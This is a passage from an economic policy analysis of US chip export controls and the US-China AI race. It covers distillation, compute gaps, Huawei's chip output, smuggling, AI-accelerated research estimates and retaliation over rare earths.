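Open-weight models spread ability faster than staff who change jobs, because a company can download a model the day it appears. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that developers' modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the official releases on standard tests, most clearly for small models. American and Chinese researchers used Chinese open-weight models at similar rates, and Chinese developers used American ones extensively. Knowledge therefore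 flows both ways, as it did between chipmakers in the 1980s. But an American developer that reveals little of its own work can still read everything DeepSeek publishes.

Anyone who wants to run a large open-weight model still needs chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte each, the parameters alone fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200s.

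### Distillation

Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model without knowing how its owner built it. The follower sends the model many questions and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $400,000 at $20 per million tokens, whereas OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. The follower still needs chips to train on the answers. It also learns mostly what the stronger model can already do, so distillation shortens a lag but is unlikely to put the follower ahead.

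On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models. But the technique is common and not in itself illegal, and developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard method, according to the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

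The two sides also dispute how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each view suits the side that holds it, since a large role for distillation makes the chip controls look less like a failure, and a smaller role means Chinese engineers deserve more of the credit.

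The test scores don't show whether Chinese developers relied mainly on distillation. If they did, their models would probably be weakest where American models refuse to answer. Kimi K3's poor result on cyberattacks fits that pattern, but Moonshot may have trained it less on such tasks. DeepSeek's R1 is evidence of independent skill. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek could not have copied it directly, yet R1 briefly matched the best American model in February 2025, according to Business Today. Distillation probably explains part of how quickly Chinese models follow American releases, but less of their developers' ability to train good models.

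A leader can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts, hiding a model's reasoning, or delaying the release. If a developer uses a new model internally for three months before selling it, rivals have to wait three months longer to start copying it, but the developer earns no customer revenue from the model during that time.

### Falling compute needs

Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to about a sixth after one year. A follower with less compute can therefore reach the leader's current level by waiting until the compute it has is enough.

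If the leader trains with R times as much compute and the follower learns every new method immediately, the follower's lag in months is 12 × ln(R)/ln(6). The lag is about five months when R is 2, seven when R is 3, and 15 when R is 10. Christian Chung, a former US intelligence officer, estimates in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States owns roughly ten times as many advanced AI chips as China. The observed lag of seven months corresponds to an R of less than 3.

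The observed lag is shorter partly because a single training run needs only a small part of a country's chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published unusually detailed data on the company's models in December 2026. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). About 29,000 H200s could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% of their top speed, and Chinese companies had many times that number on order in January 2026.

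Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. He cites three successive Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, which had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index still rose from 130 to 133 to 140, because the company had improved the later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Epoch AI measures progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, so those ten points equal more than eight months of progress.

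These findings suggest that a follower can copy a known method with modest compute. Finding new methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip controls therefore probably do more to keep a rival from leading than from following.

Some methods also help a small follower less than the leader. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many work better in larger training runs. In his invented example, one technique multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by 4 at 10^25. If the follower's efficiency improved fourfold a year instead of sixfold, a tenfold compute handicap would put it about 20 months behind instead of 15.

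### Revenue, customers and data

A leader can spend its revenue on more research. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI later cut its reported revenue, which makes the last figure doubtful. Chinese developers earn far less from AI, but Alibaba can pay for research out of its other businesses. A government that wants a national champion can also pay, as European governments did for Airbus.

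Customers also give developers information. When a programmer corrects an AI agent's code, the agent's developer learns where its model fails and can train the next one on similar tasks. A company that releases open weights learns nothing from the copies that other firms run. But many applications use several models, so rival developers often see much the same work.

Customers' habits have not protected the leader much so far, since Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI started with far more users.

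### AI that speeds up AI research

A leader's largest potential advantage is that it can use its own models to build better ones. The analyst Ajeya Cotra and others think this could compound, since each improved model would speed up work on the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, though, because most of the work may go into failed experiments.

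METR staff spent 11 weeks with Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

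*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the acceleration is also hard to see in public models alone. Epoch AI associates the arrival of reasoning models with a two- to threefold faster trend. METR's baseline period includes models from before and after that change, so some of the speed-up may come from it.

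A doubling of AI progress would imply a much larger boost to researchers' productivity. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) supposes that better algorithms normally supply 60% of progress and growing compute supplies 40%. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve 160/60, or about 2.7, times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in finding algorithms, labour has to become 2.7 squared, or about seven, times as productive. Cotra guesses that the real figure is about ten, because the easiest ideas are found first, and Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

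Under the same assumptions, replacing human researchers with AI agents would make a shortage of chips more damaging. A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of the compute has 32% of the leader's research input (the square root of a tenth). If AI agents do the labour instead, the follower can run only a tenth as many of them, and its research input falls to 10%. This is a strong argument that restricting compute could lengthen a lead in the future, even if it has done little so far. But it depends on agents replacing human researchers almost completely, which hasn't happened yet.

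By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, and the company attributed this to more compute and investment in its organisation.

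Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measured trend and the company had little to gain from understating its progress. But AI may have begun to help more in the weeks between the two statements.

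Anthropic has been cautious about what it has observed. In the first week of November, as Cotra notes, it said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. In an amended S-1 on 10 November it said it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

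### A follower eight months behind

Suppose the frontier rises by 1.2 index points a month, close to Epoch's 14 a year, and a follower is eight months behind, a gap of 9.6 points. The gap stays the same, in both points and months, as long as both keep that pace.

Suppose the leader's research speed doubles, to 2.4 points a month. The follower may copy everything the leader does with an eight-month delay, which keeps its lag at eight months, or it may continue at its old pace. The table shows the gap in points for both cases and the lag in months for the second.

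| Months after the leader speeds up | Gap if the follower copies | Gap if it keeps its old pace | Lag at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 points | 9.6 points | 8 months |
| 4 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 8 |
| 8 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 8 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 10 |
| 24 | 19.2 | 38.4 | 16 |

When the leader speeds up, the gap in ability starts to widen at once. The lag in months stays the same for the first eight months, because the follower is still passing levels the leader reached earlier, at its old pace. An estimate of the lag in months can therefore miss the acceleration until the gap in ability has doubled.

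If the follower's research speeds up at the same time, perhaps because it can rent the same AI tools, the gap stays at 9.6 points but the lag falls to four months, because both are progressing twice as fast. A shrinking lag in months may mean only that everyone is moving faster.

Epoch's comparison of open-weight and closed models may already show something like this. The average lag of four months corresponded to an average gap of eight points, or two points a month, about 1.7 times the older trend. This is weak evidence because Epoch did not design the two averages for this calculation, but the result is in the same direction as METR's estimate.

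The gap after a year depends heavily on how much the leader speeds up. If the follower kept its old pace, the gap would be 11 points at METR's lowest figure for the speed-up, 1.1 times, and 37 points at its highest, 2.9 times. The 1.4 times that METR found across all developers would give about 15 points.

A wider gap raises the leader's rents only if customers will pay for the extra ability. In the opening example, the premium was $1 billion a month however far behind the follower was. If doubling the gap doubled the premium, a steady eight-month lead would clear $13 billion on each model instead of $5 billion. But if most customers were content with last year's ability, a faster leader would earn little more, and the follower's cheaper models would keep taking the leader's older business.

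## What the chip controls have done since 2022

Chip controls can lengthen an American lead only if they leave Chinese developers short of compute. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak arithmetic speed. China has between 5% and 13% of the world's AI compute, depending on which chips an estimate includes.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes chips made in China, traces about 10% of AI compute since 2022 to China and 72% to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms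 rent abroad, and estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's supply, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so China's share can fall while its stock of chips grows. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and a few smaller restricted markets had brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. The controls probably don't explain all of that share's drop to about 10%, because American spending on data centres would have risen sharply anyway.

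### Huawei's chips

In 2024, Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 200,000 AI chips, while Chinese buyers legally obtained about a million from Nvidia (Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

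The Ascend looks better if the buyer cares about price and memory. At a likely price of $20,000, it offers about 30% as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's $40,000 B300, but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. This makes it an expensive substitute for training, which depends more on arithmetic, and a fairly good one for serving models to customers. Its immature software makes it worse in practice than its specifications imply. DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western chips when SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* appeared.

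Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how good Huawei's AI chips can get. China cannot buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that makes Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC can fit more with older machines by printing each layer in several passes, but that is slow and spoils more chips.

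For now, memory is the tighter limit. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stock in 2026. About 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output under different assumptions about memory.

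| Year and source of memory | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 115,000 | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled memory | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

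The later rows are rough because they depend on product plans that both companies may change. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by linking more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard system, but chips far apart in such a large system exchange data more slowly.

While memory is in short supply, Huawei resembles the rival in the foreclosure example that has a fixed stock of home-made chips, which strengthens the case for refusing sales. As Chinese memory makers grow, Huawei will become more like the rival that could easily expand its factory, and the case will weaken.

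### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted by the end of 2025. Most of these come from two cases, one involving $2.5 billion of servers from the American firm Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company whose data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, allowed for false allegations and got about 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles and got about 700,000.

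The combined estimate is 660,000, about a third of the compute inside China, but the 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. Trade statistics also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit group that investigates illicit trade, found that some Chinese universities and research institutes had probably acquired restricted Nvidia chips directly.

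AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a newer, higher figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is about a million chips.

Smuggled chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Nvidia still earns its usual margin on these chips, which it sells to middlemen. A leaky ban therefore raises the price in China as an export tax would, but smugglers collect the markup instead of the government.

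In the chip-margin example, suppose smuggling adds $15 to the rival's cost per chip. The rival buys ten chips, the home model developer earns $625, and the chipmaker earns its $20 margin on each chip, so national income is $825. National income would be $800 with free sales, $900 with an airtight ban on a rival that has no other source of chips, and $975 with an official tax of $15 per chip. Smuggling makes the ban less effective against the rival, but it also lets the chipmaker keep some of the profit it would lose under an airtight ban.

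### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent American chips that stay outside China. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign compute makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 (*ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, 2026). That share could have reached 32% in 2027, and about two-thirds of the demand went to Southeast Asia.

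Washington may have left this route open on purpose. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that it let the US government see what Chinese companies were doing, preserved business for American cloud firms and gave Washington leverage to use later. The route also earned money on chips that the United States had forbidden China to buy. The drawback was that a developer in Beijing could train on Nvidia's newest chips.

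The November 2026 licence rule has begun to close the cloud route. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that providers or customers have delayed or cancelled since then. Chinese labs may respond by training at home and serving customers from abroad. Before the rule took effect, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe (Hess 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

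### What Chinese developers say about shortages

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship. One of the sources attributed the delay partly to American safeguards against distillation and said the compute rule could push the launch into 2027. The company instead released GLM-5.4, a redesign of an existing model about a quarter of the size.

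If each release still lands as close to the frontier as before, lengthening Moonshot's release interval from six months to twelve adds about three months to its average lag, because its newest model is then six months old on average instead of three. In the earlier example of a developer that releases a model every six months, three more months of lead were worth $6 billion a year. Moonshot's delay would add that much lead only if Moonshot would otherwise have been the first rival to catch up.

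That estimate is in line with *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), which reports that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. But companies have reason to overstate their chip shortages if they want looser controls, and to understate them if they want investors.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

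DeepSeek also shows why the controls took time to have an effect. High-Flyer, the investment firm behind it, had spent roughly $180 million on two data centres before it founded the company, and only four other Chinese companies owned as many chips at the time (CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*). DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

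Chinese researchers have also adapted to the shortage. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards subjects such as model compression and cheaper ways to run models. Around major American policy changes, Chinese developers also copied open language-model projects to modify more often, with weekly copies per project rising by 0.143, compared with 0.012 for American developers. The timing fits a response to the controls, but DeepSeek and others were also releasing much better open models in those years, which would attract developers anyway.

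In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) credits this open approach with keeping Chinese labs close to the frontier despite their lack of compute. If that is right, methods that anyone can use have made up for part of what the controls took from China.

### Nvidia's lost sales and the shortage of chips

China had imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips by April 2025, when Washington began to require a licence to export them there. Nvidia could not easily sell its stock elsewhere, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion. It told investors that it had lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and would lose about $8 billion in the next. AMD took a charge of about $800 million on a similar chip and expected to lose $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025.

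These losses hardly slowed Nvidia's growth. Its quarterly revenue doubled in the year to October 2026, and China accounted for only $2.4 billion, or about 2%, of revenue in the final quarter. Buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than factories could make.

A ban costs less during a shortage because the factory can make chips for other customers instead. Suppose the United States refuses to sell China 100,000 chips on which Nvidia would have earned $20,000 each. With no other buyers, the country loses $2 billion. If 90% of the capacity goes to chips for other customers at the same margin, it loses $200 million. In the chip-margin example with a substitute that costs $15 more, redirecting 90% of the capacity raises the break-even margin for a ban tenfold, from $11.25 to $112.50, so almost any ban that raises the rival's costs would gain the country more than it loses.

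Chips already built for one country are an exception, as Nvidia's H20 charge shows. A government that wants to cut off a customer loses less by doing so before the factory starts the order.

Chinese orders can also delay American ones. The January 2026 rule forbids this but includes no way to check for it, so the Institute for Progress worked out a test. An export counts as a diversion if, for instance, it uses up stock that American customers would have bought, delaying their orders.

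Rental prices suggest that the shortage was real and has begun to ease. Renting an Nvidia B300 cost $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, according to an index by the start-up Liquid Compute. By 24 November the price had fallen to $7.19, and Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese tenants were offering their capacity to American buyers (The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026)).

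At the lower price, an American developer that rents 100,000 of these chips all year saves about $460 million. The chip-margin example leaves out this gain from the ban because home developers in that example always buy chips at cost. The remote-access rule may not have caused the whole price drop, though, since Liquid Compute's chief executive said that prices had already started to fall in October.

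### Suppliers without a queue of buyers

Export controls affect many companies besides Nvidia. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024) compares American firms whose Chinese customers came under export controls with similar firms that had no such customers.

Shares of suppliers affected by the controls fell about 2.5% more than the market's movements would predict. The suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits, employment and bank borrowing also fell. They dropped Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

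If investors judged correctly and expect a 5% return, a $130 billion loss in market value corresponds to about $6.5 billion a year in lost profit. Some of the fall may reflect fear of Chinese retaliation rather than lost orders. The study also covers many products, mostly from years before the AI boom, so it is weak evidence of what a ban on AI chips costs during a shortage. It is better evidence of the cost of controls on chipmaking equipment, or of controls on chips if factories have spare capacity in the future.

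### Third countries

The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied to 17 of the EU's 27 members, and two European commissioners objected on the day Washington published it. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explained that the rule restricted almost everyone and then granted exemptions so that data centre companies would have to report where their chips went. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* predicted that the rule would hurt operators with big plans in places such as Malaysia, India and Brazil, but would not reduce total chip sales much, since American cloud companies would build more elsewhere. Washington dropped the rule, so nobody could test that forecast.

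The remote-access rule of November 2026 provides a partial test. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of data centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has links to China, or up to 63% if every unknown tenant is Chinese. Data centres in the region have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, and local banks are the largest lenders. The rule also hurts American investors, since US private equity firms own four of the ten largest operators there and were considering selling all four when it arrived.

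In June 2026 the United States extended its controls beyond chips, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, from its Mythos and Fable lines. Officials were reportedly worried about the models' hacking ability. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from other users, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

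The June order worked against the chip controls in income terms, because the controls raise national income only if foreign customers keep paying American developers, and the order cut off those customers. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, run open-weight models on their own machines and pool resources with their neighbours. They doubt that many of these countries could train leading models themselves, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI.

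The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this advice would send some customers to American developers' main rivals. These models are also still worse than leading American models for some purposes. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while leading American models reached step 28.5.

There is no sign that customers left in large numbers. Anthropic's revenue in the three months after June was higher than in the previous six months combined. But demand was growing so fast that it could have hidden some losses, and a foreign government that decides to reduce its dependence will take years to do it.

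### Two readings of the evidence

Supporters argue that the controls limit China's compute in the years when it matters most. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after President Trump approved sales of the H200, McGuire argues that the controls should stay because Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia. On this view, China has little compute, and every Nvidia chip sold there adds some that Huawei could not supply.

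Critics reply that the controls have given Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of selling to China. Chinese developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to make Huawei's work, and Huawei learns from their complaints what to fix. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could improve Huawei's software faster than its published plans suggest, although the process has barely begun. The 1986 price floors on memory chips similarly brought profits to foreign chipmakers that the American government had not meant to help.

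The two readings make different predictions, which the table sets beside the evidence so far.

| Question | If the controls mainly hold China back | If they mainly help Huawei | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| What limits Huawei's sales? | Memory and equipment | Too few customers | Memory and equipment |
| What happens when Washington reopens sales? | Beijing still steers buyers to Huawei | Buyers return to Nvidia and Huawei loses orders | Beijing blocked the H20 and discouraged the H200 |
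| Which chips do Chinese labs train on? | Nvidia's, wherever they can get them | Increasingly Huawei's | Mostly Nvidia's, after DeepSeek's failed attempt |
| Does the gap in chip output narrow? | Slowly | Quickly | Huawei is still under 4% of Nvidia |

Most of this evidence favours supporters of the controls for now. The strongest evidence is that Huawei is short of memory, not customers. If it can already sell every chip it makes, a ban on Nvidia's chips cannot raise its output this year, though it can raise Huawei's prices and so pay for more investment. If the controls had doubled Huawei's cumulative sales, its unit costs would be about 20% lower at the learning rate Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, but Huawei cannot double its sales while it is short of parts.

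Beijing has banned the H20 and, according to the Institute for Progress, another reduced-performance Nvidia chip, which suggests that Huawei would have had a protected market even without US controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* similarly finds that the H200 decision helps Chinese labs in the short run but does not appear to change China's push to make its own chips. Beijing might not have pushed so hard, though, if Washington had never cut off Chinese buyers, and evidence from after 2022 cannot settle this.

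The critics' argument applies mainly to finished chips, because controls on equipment and memory stop Huawei from serving the market that the chip ban leaves to it. A government could sell China moderately good chips and still withhold the machines for making them. But to win customers from Huawei against Beijing's wishes, the chips would have to be much better than the H20. The reduced version of Blackwell that Trump discussed in 2025 would have had 12 to 17 times the H20's computing power, and selling it would have given Chinese labs most of what the ban denies them.

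### Whether advanced AI arrives soon

Both readings can be right at different times, so the value of the controls depends on when AI becomes powerful enough for a lead to matter a lot. Huawei is very unlikely to close the gap by 2030, but by then China might have its own advanced lithography machines, and its memory makers will have had years of practice.

An invented example shows how the timing matters. Suppose that China would have 20% of the world's compute without the controls. With them, it has 8% until 2030, and then its growing chip industry adds two percentage points a year. The table uses the earlier formula for a follower's lag to convert the difference into months. The formula assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year and that American compute is the same with or without the controls.

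| Year advanced AI arrives | China's share without controls | China's share with controls | Change in the American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 8% | 6 months longer |
| 2033 | 20% | 14% | 2 months longer |
| 2036 | 20% | 20% | none |
| 2040 | 20% | 28% | 2 months shorter |

If advanced AI arrives in either 2029 or 2040, the controls lengthen the expected lead as long as the chance of 2029 is above about 27%. The case for them is stronger if Beijing would have built much of the industry anyway. If China's share in 2040 would have reached 24% without the controls, they shorten the lead in 2040 by only about one month, and the chance of 2029 only has to exceed about 14%.

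An early arrival could also matter more than the table shows. If AI agents take over most research, a compute shortage will hurt a follower more, so the six months could become much longer. But an industry that China builds because of the controls will still exist after 2040 and would compete with Nvidia in every other country.

The chip profits that the United States gives up are also likely to grow. If supply catches up with demand in the 2030s, Nvidia will lose a sale with each refused order, and by then Huawei may be able to fill that order.

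## Retaliation and racing

Chinese firms have responded to the chip controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and making their own. Beijing can also answer with subsidies and export controls. Most of the gains in the earlier examples depend on the foreign government doing nothing.

### When both governments act

In the quantity example, a home subsidy of $15 a unit raised national income from $400 to $450. If the foreign government subsidises its firm too, the home country's best subsidy falls by $1 a unit for every $4 a unit the other side pays. If both governments keep adjusting their subsidies in response to each other, they settle on $12 a unit each. Each firm then makes 24 units and the price falls to $52. Each country earns $12 a unit after paying for its subsidy, or $288 in total, compared with $400 if neither subsidised.

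Neither government gains by stopping alone. If only the home government pays the $12 subsidy, its country earns $448 and the other earns $256. Subsidizing therefore raises a country's earnings by $48 if the other government doesn't subsidize and by $32 if it does. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each government does better by subsidizing whatever the other does, yet both countries end up worse off than if neither had subsidized.

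Governments that withhold inputs face the same problem. Suppose the home country makes the chips that both firms need, the foreign country refines a metal that both need, and each government can raise the rival firm's unit cost by $15 by refusing to sell. The table leaves out profit on the inputs.

| Policy | Home income | Foreign income | Change for customers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither acts | $400 | $400 | – |
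| Home subsidises by $12 | $448 | $256 | +$168 |
| Both subsidise by $12 | $288 | $288 | +$352 |
| Home withholds its input | $625 | $100 | −$188 |
| Both withhold | $225 | $225 | −$350 |

A subsidy war costs the two countries a combined $224, but customers elsewhere gain more than that. When both countries withhold, everyone loses, because both firms pay for worse substitutes.

The result changes if the governments tax the inputs instead. A tax of $15 a unit on each side raises the price to $70, the same as when both withhold, but each government collects $225. Each country then has $450, more than with free trade. The taxes happen to raise the price to what a monopolist would charge, so customers elsewhere pay for the gain.

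Retaliation can be much weaker than the original measure and still cancel its benefit. If the home government adds $15 to the foreign firm's cost, a response that adds $7.50 to the home firm's cost returns home income to $400. The response also raises foreign income from $100 to about $156, so the foreign government has good reason to retaliate.

### How long restraint can last

Governments deal with each other year after year, which gives them a reason to hold back. Suppose each supplies inputs until the other withholds them, then withholds its own for good. A government that breaks this truce gains $225 in the first year and loses $175 in every later year. Keeping the truce is worthwhile if the government values a dollar next year at more than about 56 cents today. For a similar truce on subsidies, the threshold is 30 cents. At ordinary interest rates, both truces should hold.

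Truces on inputs hold less well if breaches are hard to see. A government that values next year's dollar at 90 cents will break the truce if it expects to hide the breach for more than about five years. In the aircraft dispute, the first tariffs authorised by the WTO came 15 years after the first complaints in 2004.

Governments also have less reason for restraint if they believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI will soon give one country an unbeatable advantage. A government that sees an even chance of this each year values next year's income less than half as much as the same income this year. That is too little to sustain the truce on inputs, though enough to sustain the one on subsidies.

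A treaty can help by making breaches visible and penalising the offender by more than it gains. But *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) notes that trade agreements let governments break the ordinary rules for reasons such as national security. When China complained to the WTO about the American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that it was the wrong place to settle questions of national security.

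Moving first does not avoid the problem either. In the example here, once the home government has withheld chips, the foreign government earns $225 by retaliating and $100 by doing nothing, so it retaliates. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China’s Head*, a study of the Biden-era restrictions, also uses models in which one side moves first, but concludes that the United States could force difficult trade-offs on China.

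### What China's rare-earth controls won

China is best placed to retaliate by restricting rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. China has already used other metals to retaliate directly for chip controls. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

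On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced broad tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. In May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week. The two governments agreed that month to cut their tariffs, but the United States complained that China was still holding back licences, and the United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China.

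The two sides eased these measures over the summer. Washington lifted the software restrictions in early July and told Nvidia later that month that it would license the H20 chip again. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied the H20 decision to the agreement on magnets.

On 29 September Washington extended its blacklists to companies at least half-owned by listed firms. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its export controls. It also claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value, copying the way American chip rules reach goods made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its October rules for a year but kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. The United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and halved a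 20% tariff linked to the fentanyl trade.

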